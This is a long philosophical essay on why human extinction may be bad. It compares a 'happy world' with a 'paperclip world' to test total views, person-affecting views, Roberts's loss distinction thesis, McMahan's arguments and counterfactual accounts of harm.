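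The same reasoning can favour survival even when survival makes the world worse. If one more generation of ten people carries on their projects, the ten gain 50 units and the generation before them gains another 50. But if those ten successors each have a welfare of −50, creating them adds 500 units of misery. Handfield thinks such a conflict is almost certain if humanity lasts long enough, because the universe will eventually become hostile to life.

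This kind of loss can occur even if no one is left to care, because it is a loss to people who cared while they were alive. An Epicurean will reject it for the same reason they reject any other harm to the dead. Handfield allows that extinction would be very bad for those affected, but argues that it need not be an utter catastrophe.

### Unfinished business

In 1978, Jonathan Bennett wrote that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because humanity has unfinished long-term endeavours. He treated this as a personal preference, and did not think the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, turns the preference into a claim about value that other people might have reason to accept.

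Knutzen distinguishes between continuing something valuable and making progress towards a goal. Art is worth continuing but has no obvious end point. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, so it can get closer to completion. Scheffler's account is mostly about preserving the things we are attached to, and it would allow culture to stay the same for ever. For Knutzen, the conversion is bad partly because it stops valuable projects that people have already started.

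Suppose the hundred and the ten have mapped nine-tenths of the stars in their galaxy, and the later people would finish the map. The earlier people would then share in the achievement even if they died before it was complete, just as a relay runner on the first leg shares in her team's win. But Knutzen thinks it would be narcissistic to care mainly about our own contribution. Someone who has never looked through a telescope can still hope that others will finish the map.

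The value of finishing a project also doesn't have to come from greater welfare. Knutzen thinks it would be meaningful to find out how common intelligent life is in the universe even if scientific progress made nobody better off. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent, but it isn't a reason for future people to exist.

Unlike the total view, this view limits how much can be lost. If the first 50 later people finish the map, the other 950 add nothing to this value. If the map was already complete at the turning point, or nobody had ever begun a project with a goal, there would be no unfinished project to regret. Knutzen accepts this result because the view is meant to explain only part of what is bad about extinction. Knutzen leaves open how to weigh this part against welfare.

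Knutzen also imagines people all over the world holding up lights in a pattern that would look beautiful from space, though nobody will ever see it and the participants get nothing out of it. That would be pointless, and perhaps a finished map is too. Knutzen replies that science, unlike the lights, is organized around something of genuine value and can give meaning to people's lives. This reply works for the happy world, where people understand and care about the map. But if the conversion left a machine that completed the map with nobody to read it, the result would be much more like the lights.

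Handfield is sceptical that progress is good in itself. If humanity will discover a certain number of chemical elements, it doesn't seem better to spread the discoveries over a longer period. Handfield also doesn't think a long history is better just because it is long. Suppose two species contain the same number of equally good lives, but one is crowded and dies out quickly, while the other is sparse and survives much longer. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either.

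It is more plausible that the highest achievement in a history matters. But then there is no further reason to continue once humanity has passed its peak, and there may be a reason to stop. Handfield cites Thomas Hurka's observation that many people think Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last fights. If the 1,000 later people would only make inferior copies of earlier work, someone who cared only about achievement might prefer the universe that is turned into paperclips.

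### Sacrifices made for later generations

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue in "Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past" (2020) that we would wrong past people by letting humanity end. Some of them made grave sacrifices for future generations, which will be worthwhile only if those generations exist and have lives worth living. If 20 of the hundred gave up work they loved to dig a canal useful only to the 1,000, then on their view the sacrifice would not be worthwhile in the paperclip world, because no one would ever use the canal.

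An accident wrongs nobody, but it still leaves the canal unused. The size of this loss depends on how much past people gave up and for what purpose, so there is no such loss if nobody sacrificed anything for the future. The loss also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of missing lives, since a few hundred people using the canal might be enough to make the digging worthwhile.

Knutzen doubts that obligations to the dead help explain why extinction is bad. Such obligations would also give the dead a strong hold over the living. If the ten freely decided to have no children, they would have to justify that decision to 20 dead people who never asked them whether they wanted a canal. Kaczmarek and Beard could answer that a duty to the dead can give way to more important considerations, but then the duty may be too weak to explain why extinction seems so terrible.

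### How identical pasts can differ in value

The canal diggers do and feel exactly the same things in both worlds, and nothing that happens later can change that. But whether their work succeeds depends on what happens afterwards. Similarly, a relay runner can run the first leg in exactly the same way whether the team goes on to win or lose.

Moore's principle of organic unities is one way to account for this. According to the principle, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. If two things are worth a and b on their own, together they may be worth a + b + c, where c is the value of their combination. Suppose that finishing the star map is worth 500 units, and that we leave out the welfare of the 1,000:

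| | Happy world | Paperclip world |
|---|---|---|
| The shared past | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| The ten's remaining years | 400 | 0 |
| The completed project as a whole | 500 | 0 |
| Total | 9,300 | 8,400 |

Moore held that a part keeps the same value whatever whole it belongs to, so he would put the 500 in a separate row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative on which the value of the part itself changes, so the shared past would be worth 8,900 in the happy world and 8,400 in the paperclip world. The totals are the same under both methods, but who has lost something can differ. On Moore's method, the missing value belongs to the history as a whole, and none of the hundred has to be worse off. On the alternative, their work itself is worth less in the paperclip world, which fits better with Handfield's shared goods and with the idea that the canal diggers' sacrifice was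 in vain.

We need to know about the past to compare the two worlds on either method, as we did on the average view. But Parfit's objection about ancient Egypt is less troubling here, because it isn't strange that what people started affects whether there is something worth finishing.

The figure of 500 is invented, and neither Moore's principle nor Knutzen's account gives a way to work out a real one. On the total view, an extra 500 would add little to the gap of 80,400. For someone neutral about the 1,000, it would more than double the loss, from 400 to 900.

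## Whether someone who never exists can lose anything

Of the 80,400 units that separate the two worlds, 80,000 are in the lives of people who exist only in the happy world. One of them, Lucy, has 80 good years in the happy world and never exists in the paperclip world. If never existing means that she loses those years, and her loss matters as much as anyone else's, then the total loss is 80,400 units even on a person-affecting view.

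### Whether existing is better for Lucy

Many person-affecting views rely on the argument that living can't be better for someone than never living. If it were, the argument goes, never living would be worse for that person, but there would be no one for it to be worse for. Pummer quotes John Broome's version of this argument in *The Worseness of Nonexistence* and disputes it.

Some philosophers reject the first step. They think living can be better for Lucy if she actually exists, even though never living would not be worse for her if she doesn't. People in the happy world could then truthfully say they are better off for existing, which fits how many of us feel about our own lives. But then whether the conversion affects Lucy's good depends on which world is actual, and we wanted to compare the worlds without knowing that.

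Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, holds that existing can be better for a person than never existing. On her view, Lucy has zero welfare in the paperclip world, which is less than 80. Bykvist (2024), in *The Existence Puzzles*, a review of Roberts's book of the same name, discusses her comparison with a kitchen that has no sugar and so contains zero sugar. Bykvist replies that everyone can agree that the paperclip world contains none of Lucy's welfare. But to be worse off there, she would have to be at a lower level of welfare, and she can't be at any level if she doesn't exist. Similarly, a pupil who scores zero in an exam has done worse than one who scores 80, but someone who never enrolled at the school hasn't done badly.

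Pummer argues that Lucy must lose something by never existing if early death is as bad as most of us think. Suppose a developing being becomes a person when some mental capacity reaches a threshold. In one case, an accident destroys the being a second after it reaches the threshold, so Lucy dies and loses 80 good years. In the other, the accident happens when the being is just short of the threshold, so Lucy never exists. The two beings are almost exactly alike, but on Broome's view Lucy loses nothing in the second case. If she would have lived another 1,080 years, the difference between the cases would be 1,080 years. Pummer finds it implausible that such a small difference in the facts could make such a large difference in value. A vague threshold doesn't help much, because it would then be unclear whether two nearly identical accidents differ enormously in value.

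The time-relative interest account avoids this jump because someone who has existed for one second has hardly any stake in the life ahead. Pummer also has to say who suffers the loss when Lucy never exists. One suggestion is that in such comparisons "Lucy" refers to a possible life, not a person. Another, which Pummer finds more attractive, is that merely possible people exist but never live a concrete life. This would answer Broome, but it means accepting a substantial metaphysical claim to defend a view about extinction.

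### Good for someone without being better

McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, agrees with Broome but thinks that existing can still be a noncomparative benefit to Lucy. Existing is good for her if the good things in her life outweigh the bad, and we don't need to imagine a Lucy who misses out.

We can still compare two lives the same person might have. If we can create Lucy with 80 good years, create her with 60, or create nobody, the longer life is better for her than the shorter one. Neither is better for her than never existing. McMahan calls the benefits of being caused to exist "existential benefits" and contrasts them with "ordinary benefits" to people who will exist anyway. The same good can be both. If a friend gives Lucy a book, the book is an ordinary benefit of the friend's act and an existential benefit of whatever led to her birth. So if someone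 stops the conversion, the ten get 400 units of ordinary benefit, and the 1,000 get 80,000 units of existential benefit.

Derek Parfit came to a similar view in his unfinished paper *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). We can judge a weightlifter by the weight she lifts, he argues, but we can't tell how good a sports team is without knowing how it does against other teams. Parfit thinks most benefits are like the weightlifter's strength. Friendship, for example, is good in itself, even though having friends is also better than having none.

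He then proposes what he calls the Wide Principle, on which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. The people who would have benefited more don't have to exist in both outcomes. In Parfit's own extinction case, everyone chooses a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but makes them unable to have children. If the ten did this, and all their years were good, the total would be:

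(100 × 80) + (10 × 1,000) = 18,000

That is 70,800 less than in the happy world. The treatment is worse for nobody, so on a narrow person-affecting principle it can't make the outcome worse. On the Wide Principle, the outcome is worse in one way, because the treatment benefits the ten much less than survival would have benefited the 1,000.

If we add up all the benefits, the Wide Principle ranks outcomes as the total view does, and so implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Beard and Kaczmarek describe a later version in which the amount each person benefits also matters. Parfit didn't think this version could avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by itself. But the total benefit and the benefit to each person both favour the happy world, because its later people live as well as anyone before them and the ten do better there than in the paperclip world.

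The Wide Principle changes the reason for counting the 80,000. Under it, happiness matters because it is good for people like Lucy, so the objection that the total view treats people as containers for welfare has less force. Strictly speaking, though, Lucy loses nothing in the paperclip world. That world lacks something that would have been good for her, but showing that this makes it worse requires a further claim.

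Parfit supports that claim by considering suffering. Suppose Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. It would clearly be worse if Sam existed, because his life would be bad for him, even though never existing would not have been better for him. Parfit thinks we can't plausibly accept this kind of harm but deny existential benefits. He allows that our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them, but thinks they differ only in degree.

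### Reasons that depend on a person existing

Many people think the difference is more than one of degree. According to the procreation asymmetry, the misery in Sam's life is a strong reason not to create him, but the happiness in Lucy's is no reason to create her. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, distinguishes this claim about reasons from the claim about value that Sam's life would make the world worse but Lucy's wouldn't make it better. He defends the claim about reasons and derives the claim about value from it.

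Frick thinks the usual mistake is to treat well-being as something to maximize. We don't treat other values that way. Justice matters, but it would be absurd to create people so that they could treat one another justly. Promises are a closer comparison. We have a reason not to make a promise we can't keep, but no reason to make one just because we could keep it. Keeping a promise matters because the person we made it to has a claim on us, and nobody has that claim until we promise.

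Frick explains both halves of the asymmetry with a single requirement, to make sure that anyone we create has a life at least worth living. We can satisfy it by creating someone happy or by creating nobody. With Lucy, both options satisfy it, so it gives us no reason to choose one over the other. With Sam, the only way to satisfy it is not to create him. Frick compares this to climbing Mount Everest, where a climber will need an oxygen mask. The climber has a reason to stay at home if he doesn't have a mask, but having one doesn't give him a reason to climb.

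The requirement applies before anyone is created. If the reason arose only once Sam existed, it would come too late to count against creating him.

The requirement treats happiness and misery differently, so Frick needs an independent argument for it. He argues that people's well-being matters because people matter, not the other way round. People matter because of properties they have, such as the ability to choose their own ends. If Lucy never exists, she has no properties, so there is no reason to regret that she isn't happy.

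The blog post *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that Frick conflates two distinctions. A reason to act for Lucy's sake is different from a reason to produce a larger total of happiness, but it doesn't follow that the first kind applies only if she exists. Parfit's view is a counterexample, because he values Lucy's happiness for her sake and still counts it as a reason to create her. The comparison with promises is also weaker than it looks, since we usually see no good in making and keeping a pointless promise, but Lucy's life would be good for her.

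Frick presents a later version of the theory in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). Bykvist and Campbell criticize that version in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2025), but consider it more plausible than earlier accounts of the asymmetry.

Frick also appeals to ordinary practice, using an example of Broome's. When we decide how much to spend on safer roads, we count the lives saved but ignore all the descendants those people will have. This suggests we don't regard extra happy lives as an improvement. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we may ignore the descendants because we have no idea how well they will live. They add that the asymmetry doesn't justify ignoring the descendants, because some will have miserable lives, which should count against safer roads even if the happy lives count for nothing.

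### McMahan's infertility pill

McMahan gives a more direct argument for counting Lucy in "Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation", an unpublished 2024 paper that Roberts sets out and answers. McMahan considers human extinction the worst practically possible outcome, and he starts from an example of Jonathan Glover's. A pill makes everyone now alive as well off as possible but also infertile, so there are no later generations.

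In our example, suppose the pill lets each of the ten live to 90 instead of 80. Together they gain 100 units, and the 1,000 later people never exist. McMahan thinks this would be worse than the happy world. It isn't worse for any existing person, so he concludes it must be worse because of the people who never exist. He adds that these people matter for their own sakes, not only because their happiness would have increased a total.

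Someone might instead think that the pill makes things worse because it destroys humanity or leaves long projects unfinished, and give no weight to Lucy's happiness. Roberts also notes that the case is hard to imagine clearly, since most people wouldn't be better off in a world with no more children. The pill case therefore supports McMahan's view only for readers who share his verdict and still hold it after setting these other losses aside.

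Roberts doesn't share his verdict, but she agrees with much of his explanation. She accepts that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, whichever world is actual, and that a happy life benefits the person who has it.

One of her examples shows why merely possible people must matter. A man creates nobody and has a welfare of 10. He could have reached 12 by creating someone to serve as his slave or organ donor, who would have had a welfare of 1. He could also have created the same person and shared his resources, leaving both at 5. To explain why it is acceptable for him to stay at 10 instead of reaching 12, we have to mention how badly that person, who never exists, would have been treated.

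### The loss distinction thesis

Roberts argues that McMahan needs one more claim, which is that a person's loss matters about equally whether or not the person exists in the world where the loss occurs. She thinks we can reject this without denying that the person matters. Her alternative is the loss distinction thesis:

*A loss that a person suffers in future x, compared with future y, is morally significant only if that person exists at some time in x.*

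A morally significant loss counts against x. It can make x worse than other futures that people could have brought about, including y, and can make choices in x wrong. Roberts calls a loss ordinary if the person exists in the future where it occurs, and existential if the person never exists there. Here is how the thesis applies to the two worlds, with one miserable person added to the happy world:

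| Who is worse off | In which world | Kind of loss | Units | Can it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten | Paperclip | Ordinary | 400 | Yes |
| The 1,000 | Paperclip | Existential | 80,000 | No |
| One miserable later person, at −50 | Happy | Ordinary | 50 | Yes |

So Roberts can say that Lucy matters, that existing would have been better for her, and that her loss doesn't make the paperclip world worse. The thesis includes no rule for combining the losses that do count. If we add them in the original example, the total is 400.

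The thesis doesn't depend on who is alive when we choose. If one of the ten sets a timer, someone who is born afterward and killed at 40 when it goes off still suffers an ordinary loss. But Pummer's two accidents are still very different under the thesis, because Lucy's loss can count only in the first.

When the ten live to 80 and have no children, the thesis implies that the outcome isn't worse than the happy world, because nobody who exists in it has lost anything. Bykvist describes another of Roberts's principles, on which adding people to a world makes it worse if this is worse for someone and better for nobody who would have existed anyway. By this principle, taking the pill is better than continuing, since the ten gain from it and the 1,000 never exist.

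Bykvist tests the principle on an imaginary man called Grumpy, who would be very slightly worse off if humanity survived. Nobody else now alive would be affected, and every future person would have a blissful life. The principle favours letting humanity die out painlessly for Grumpy's sake. Bykvist counts this against the theory, as most people surely would.

### Parity with the miserable child

McMahan's second argument starts from the half of the asymmetry that nearly everyone accepts, which is that we have a reason not to create a child who would be miserable. Whatever explains this seems to apply to a happy child too. Both children matter for their own sakes and have a great deal at stake in whether they exist. So the happiness a child would have should count in favour of creating that child.

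Roberts replies that the two cases are very similar but differ in where the loss occurs: the miserable child's loss occurs in the world where the child exists, and the happy child's in the world where the child doesn't. The loss distinction thesis implies that only the first loss can count. Roberts argues that McMahan can't simply assume the thesis is false, because that is what they disagree about.

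This shows that the asymmetry is consistent but gives McMahan little reason to accept it. Roberts says the thesis fits the natural thought that people don't have to have children but must do well by any they have. McMahan could agree that this is what parents owe and still think that happy children make the world better.

The thesis's focus on losses also matters. If a gain instead counted only when the person exists in the world where it occurs, Lucy's gain in the happy world would count, but the miserable child's gain from never existing would not. Roberts rejects this rule because it has the clearly false result that a person can't be better off never having existed. She treats a gain as significant when it reverses a significant loss, so avoiding a miserable existence counts even though the child never exists to enjoy it. This is coherent, but the direction of the asymmetry then comes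 from starting with losses, and someone who doesn't already accept the asymmetry could ask why we should start there.

### Populating a distant planet

In McMahan's third case, we can populate a distant planet with a very large number of people. It is statistically certain that most would have good lives and far fewer would have bad ones. Suppose there would be 1,000 settlers, 950 with a welfare of 80 and 50 with a welfare of −80. The happy settlers' welfare would total 76,000, and the miserable settlers' would total −4,000. If happy lives can't count in favour of creating people, only the −4,000 counts, and it seems that we must not populate the planet.

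McMahan thinks this is wrong, and that populating the planet is required. The reasoning behind the view he rejects would also favour extinction, since any long future will contain some miserable lives.

Roberts agrees that populating the planet is permissible, but denies that this is because some people's happiness makes up for other people's misery. She asks what the choice looks like for each possible settler. Each has a 95% chance of a good life and a 5% chance of a bad one:

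(0.95 × 80) − (0.05 × 80) = 72

She compares this with a gamble on behalf of your own child, who will have a welfare of zero if you do nothing. Acting would very probably make the child's welfare much higher, but might push it below zero. Most of us think you may take the gamble, even if it turns out badly. Likewise, we may take a good gamble on behalf of each settler. We may also decline it, because leaving the planet empty makes nobody worse off in a way that counts. Declining might be wrong in the case of your own child, who already exists.

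This explains well why we may have children, since every parent takes such a gamble. It helps less with the two universes, because it concerns what we may do, not which world is better. Roberts still ranks the populated planet below the empty one because of the 50 miserable settlers, and she thinks this ranking is right. Similarly, if the ten would live to 80 whether or not anyone came after them, a single miserable person among the 1,000 would make the happy world worse than a world with no later people. If an accident makes everyone infertile, nobody has taken or refused a gamble, so the point about chances doesn't make that ranking easier to accept.

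The account also requires that a chance of existing can be better for someone than no chance. Roberts can say this because she thinks existing itself can be better. Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, shows why it is difficult to say the first without the second. Adapting his proof, suppose a coin toss decides whether Lucy exists and for how long:

| | Heads | Tails |
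|---|---|---|
| Prospect 1 | 70 good years | Never exists |
| Prospect 2 | 80 good years | 70 good years |
| Prospect 3 | 70 good years | 80 good years |

If extra chances of a good life are better for Lucy, Prospect 2 is better for her than Prospect 1. Prospects 2 and 3 give her the same chances of the same lives, so they are equally good for her, and Prospect 3 must also be better than Prospect 1. Prospects 1 and 3 have the same result if the coin lands heads. If we can ignore that shared result, then 80 good years must be better for Lucy than never existing. Anyone who agrees with Broome must therefore deny either that the extra chances are better for Lucy or that we can ignore the shared result. Francis notes that they can deny the second claim when one of the possible results is non-existence.

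We can also change the planet case so that the chances disappear. Suppose the settlers are frozen embryos on a ship, and a test shows which 50 have an incurable and agonizing disease. The ship's machinery can revive all the embryos or none. The numbers are the same as before, but those 50 no longer have any chance of a good life, so under Roberts's explanation we may no longer revive the embryos. If good lives can make up for bad ones, as McMahan thinks, knowing who will suffer makes no difference. Many people would become much more reluctant once they knew, which is some evidence for Roberts's explanation. Those who would still revive the embryos seem to be relying on the happiness of the other 950.

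### Whether the missing people have a claim

The same dispute arises in contractualism, where Finneron-Burns gives no weight to Lucy's missing life because she never exists to bear a burden. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as avoiding burdens. In the happy world, Lucy is glad to be alive. That gives her a reason to reject a principle under which she would never have existed, so we don't need to imagine an objection from someone who doesn't exist.

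Finneron-Burns also argues that existence isn't an interest at all, because we have to exist before we can have interests. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that people have an interest in the kind of life they lead. If we create someone whose life is worse than nothing, we surely wrong that person, even though the burden comes from being brought into existence. So we can't rule out a benefit just because it comes in the same way.

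Finneron-Burns also objects that almost everything we do prevents someone from existing. If each of these possible people could complain, we might not be able to do anything right. Beard and Kaczmarek say that claims to existential benefits can have a lower priority than the claims of people who exist anyway, but this doesn't tell us what to do when possible people's claims conflict. Even the happy world leaves out countless people who would have been born if different couples had met. If Lucy has a claim to exist, so do they, and nearly all of these claims must go unmet whatever anyone does.

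Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that contractualism doesn't rule out such claims, and that someone who rejects them needs a further argument. They don't think their own arguments force a contractualist to accept the claims.

### How much the missing lives could count

There are many views between counting Lucy's life in full and not counting it at all. Frick mentions one on which adding a life is neutral only if the life's value falls within a certain range. If the range ends at 90 good years, Lucy's 80 years don't improve the world, but a life of 100 good years would.

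McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, defends a view on which happy lives always count, but for less. He ranks four kinds of reason from strongest to weakest, assuming that the harms and benefits are of equal size:

1. The reason not to harm someone who exists anyway
2. The reason not to cause the same harm by creating someone
3. The reason to benefit someone who exists anyway
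4. The reason to give the same benefit by creating someone

The first two kinds of reason are nearly equal in strength, but the fourth is much weaker than the third, because failing to benefit someone who exists anyway is worse for that person. In the puzzle, the years of the ten fall under the third kind, and the years of the 1,000 fall under the fourth.

McMahan admits that his view, like the critical-level view, may favour creating someone in torment over creating people with good lives. Suppose harms count twice as much as benefits. A life with 50 units of good and 30 of bad is worth living, but it counts as 50 − 60 = −10. Creating 100 such people then counts as −1,000, while creating one person with 100 units of bad and nothing good counts as only −200. McMahan thinks one can argue that his view doesn't imply this, but he still calls the problem serious.

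His unpublished paper ends with a dilemma, which Roberts quotes. If the reason to create happy people is weak, avoiding extinction matters less than many of us believe. If it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept.

The huge number of possible future people makes the dilemma less severe. Suppose having a child would leave a couple 10 units worse off overall, and the child would have 80. If creating a benefit counts for 1/100 as much as giving one to an existing person, the child's life counts for 0.8 units, so the couple have no duty to have the child. But if humanity could have 10¹⁷ more people with equally good lives, their lives would count for 8 × 10¹⁶ units, about 250,000 times the loss if 8 billion people each died 40 years early. So a weight too small to give a couple a duty to have a child can still make extinction a catastrophe. However,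 the living could then again face enormous demands for the sake of the future, which many people adopt an intermediate view to avoid.

A strong reason to have a child also doesn't have to be a duty. Someone with kidney failure may have a great deal to gain from a transplant, but we don't think a stranger must donate a kidney, and pregnancy is at least as hard on the body.

If our reason to create happy people is weak, then our reason to create a happier child instead of a less happy one is weak too, and large numbers don't help with this other part of the dilemma. In McMahan's example, a woman can take medicine for six weeks before conceiving, or conceive now and have a different child with almost no sense of smell. Most of us think she should wait, and that the reason to wait is stronger than any reason to have a child at all. McMahan can't see how this could be true, because if it is good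 to produce a better life instead of a good one, it should be at least as good to produce a better life instead of none.

Roberts objects to intermediate views because their defenders tend not to say how many existential losses it takes to outweigh one ordinary loss of the same size. Suppose it takes twenty. Roberts thinks that creating twenty more children still couldn't make up for a two-year-old's welfare falling from 10 to zero, and that thirty or forty would be no better. She gives the example of a bobcat kitten in her hands that she could either rescue or mistreat. She thinks it would not be all right to leave this kitten to suffer, however many happy kittens she bred afterwards.

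We can work out what different rates imply for the two universes. Each of the ten loses 40 units by dying early, and each new life has 80:

| Weight of a later person's good year | New lives needed to make up for one early death | Total loss in the paperclip world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, with 40 units to spare | 80,400 |
| 1/20 | 10 | 4,400 |
| 1/200 | 100 | 800 |
| 1/1,000 | 500 | 480 |
| 0 | No number is enough | 400 |

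A lower weight makes it harder to replace one person with others, but it also makes the absence of the 1,000 matter less. It is hard to see what would justify choosing any particular row between the first and the last. But the same is true of many values we weigh against one another, so this doesn't show that the right weight is zero.

The kitten example also involves mistreatment, which we don't usually think we can make up for by doing good elsewhere. It would be wrong to torment one kitten even to rescue twenty others that already exist, but nobody infers from this that the twenty don't count. An accident is a fairer test. Suppose lightning kills one of the ten at 40, and as a result 500 more people later live long, happy lives. Roberts's view implies that their happiness can't make up for the death, but this is much harder to accept without mistreatment.

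## Whether the verdict depends on what else could have happened

On the total view, the paperclip world is 80,400 units worse than the happy world but 8,400 units better than a universe that never contains any life. It is therefore bad only by comparison, unlike a universe full of torture, which would be bad whatever we compared it with. How bad the paperclip world seems depends on the alternative we have in mind.

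The happy world also falls short of other possible worlds. If there had been 10,000 later people instead of 1,000, each living 80 good years, the total would have been 808,800, which is 720,000 more than in the happy world. Hardly anyone would call the happy world a disaster for that reason. A better alternative isn't enough to make something a loss, and philosophers disagree about which alternatives matter.

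### A planet that was always lifeless

Suppose a barren planet could have supported 1,000 people for 80 good years each. The universe then has 80,000 fewer units of welfare than it could have had, as does the paperclip world without its 1,000 later people. On the total view, the two absences are equally bad. Yet people don't grieve over barren planets, and Benatar treated a similar indifference to uninhabited islands as evidence that missing happiness is no loss.

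Nobody on the planet died early, which is part of the explanation but accounts for only the ten's 400 units. The planet also has no past in which anyone began a star map or dug a canal for later generations, so someone who regrets the end of humanity mainly because of unfinished projects can consistently feel nothing about the planet.

The planet also never had any prospect of life. Suppose instead that the first cells were about to form in a warm pool when a comet boiled it away. More of us would feel that something had been lost, although nobody ever lives on the planet in either case. Our sense of loss seems to depend on where events were heading, not just on how much welfare the universe could have contained.

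Someone who holds the total view can reply that grief is a poor guide to value, since we are used to lifeless planets and have never been able to do much about them. Roberts would agree that the empty planet and the missing 1,000 are alike, but on her loss distinction thesis neither absence makes anything worse. *Modal Ethics Part II* (Roberts 2016) counts any conscious creature as a person, so the thesis also covers animals that might have lived on the planet. Someone who mourns the 1,000 but not the empty planet has to reject both positions and explain why the history before the turning point matters.

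### What would have happened otherwise

The counterfactual comparative account of harm, as Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, says that an event harms someone overall if that person would have been better off had it not occurred. The amount of harm is the difference in welfare. The deprivation account applies this idea to death. To work out how well off the person would have been without the event, we imagine the possible world most like the actual one except that the event doesn't happen.

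If the universe had not been turned into paperclips, it might not have stayed happy. Suppose an asteroid was going to kill everyone painlessly a year after the turning point. The happy world is still possible, because the asteroid might have broken up by chance, but it isn't what would have happened.

| | Welfare of the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Happy world | 800 | 88,800 |
| Asteroid a year later | 410 | 8,410 |
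| Paperclip world | 400 | 8,400 |

The conversion takes one year from each of the ten, so it harms them by 10 units in total instead of 400. It makes no difference to the 1,000, because the asteroid would have prevented them from existing anyway. But the paperclip world is still 80,400 units worse than the happy world, because that ranking is based on their complete histories. If the asteroid would have made the last year agonizing, at −2 units for each of the ten, the conversion would have benefited them by 20 units in total.

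*The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* describes two rival accounts. On the temporal account, harm makes people worse off than they were before. On the non-comparative account, people suffer harm if they are badly off. Neither easily explains how a painless death could harm anyone. After the conversion the ten aren't badly off, and it is hard to say they are worse off than before if they no longer have any level of welfare.

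The counterfactual account, however, needs a fact about what would have happened. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, imagine a driver who plans to toss a coin at a junction. One road very probably leads to treasure, and the other to kidnapping and slavery. She dies before reaching the junction, and they accept that it is therefore indeterminate whether her death was bad for her. Similarly, if the asteroid had an even chance of missing, we could say that the ten's loss is indeterminate between 10 and 400 units, or take the average, 205.

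They worry that nearly every case may be like this. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, there is a tiny chance that Ruth, had she lived past 40, would have suffered a brain injury that left her in agony for the rest of her life. If we consider every physically possible continuation, it is indeterminate whether her death was a terrible harm or a great benefit.

We could ignore freakish ways things could have gone, but this causes trouble when the actual events are freakish. Suppose Ruth drinks poison and, by a quantum fluke, it cures an illness. Drinking it benefited her. But if she hadn't drunk it, we would have ignored the possibility of the fluke and said that the poison would have killed her, so avoiding it would have been a benefit too. A universe turning into paperclips is about as freakish as events get, so the same problem arises when we judge how much harm the conversion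 does. It doesn't affect how we rank the two worlds, because we can compare them without knowing what else would have happened.

### Pre-emption and omission

Suppose two of the ten, Carl and Dana, each have a button that starts the conversion. Carl presses his, but if he hadn't, Dana would have pressed hers a minute later. On the counterfactual account, Carl has taken one minute from each of the others, and Dana, who did nothing, has taken nothing. The account therefore implies that neither has seriously harmed the others, even though the others have lost 40 years each. Philosophers call this the pre-emption problem.

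*Gene Editing, Identity and Benefit* gives another example. Two sadistic parents plan to edit an embryo so that their child has a severe disease, but restrain themselves and give her mild hay fever instead. If they hadn't given her hay fever, she would have had the disease, so the account seems to imply that they benefited her.

Hanna replies by distinguishing overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect. Carl's act can harm the others in one respect, because it kills them, even if they are hardly worse off overall. This reply preserves the account of overall harm, but we then need more than that account to judge how serious Carl's act was.

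Parfit suggested that several events can harm someone together. If Carl had not acted and Dana had not been ready to act, the others would have lived to 80, so the two together deprived each of them of 40 years. Likewise, the conversion and the approaching asteroid together deprived the ten of 400 units. *Plural harm* argues that the best-known version of this reply, by Neil Feit, is fatally flawed, and expresses doubt that any version can solve the problem. It also seems odd to say that an asteroid helped to harm people it never reached.

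*Loss Counterfactuals* defends the legal rule of leaving out other wrongs when we work out what a claimant would otherwise have had, because a wrongdoer shouldn't benefit from the fact that another wrong would have caused the same loss. Under this rule, we leave out Dana, and Carl answers for the full 40 years. But the rule is based on fairness between wrongdoers and their victims, so it doesn't justify leaving out the asteroid.

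Other philosophers change what an action is compared with. Daniel Immerman compares it with the agent doing nothing. This would explain how the sadistic parents harm their child, but not Carl's case, because Dana would have pressed her button even if he had done nothing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that Immerman's account also fails when someone performs several actions at once. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, restricts the comparison to alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises.

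Omissions raise a different problem. Suppose Nora, another of the ten, could stop the conversion by pulling a plug, but doesn't. If she had pulled it, everyone would have lived to 80, so the counterfactual account seems to imply that she harmed the others. Ben Bradley objects that merely failing to benefit people isn't harming them, as when Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them.

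Hanna answers that the account doesn't turn every failure to help into a harm, partly because a failure to act may not be an event. When someone decides not to help, we have to ask what would have happened without that decision. If Nora was never likely to pull the plug, she probably wouldn't have pulled it even without deciding not to. But if she was on her way to the plug when Carl talked her out of it, her change of mind made the others worse off by as much as his persuasion did. Hanna accepts that both would be harmful in that case, but adds that the size of a harm doesn't determine how strong the reason against causing it is.

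Justin Klocksiem distinguishes between harm occurring and an agent doing harm, so he could say that the ten suffer harm although Nora did none. In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this proposal. Even if it fails as an account of what Nora did, we can still measure how much the ten lost without deciding who caused the loss.

### A conversion that nobody could have prevented

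Bradley thinks a falling boulder harms someone in the same way whether or not anyone pushed it. By the same reasoning, the ten lose 400 units even if nobody could have stopped the conversion.

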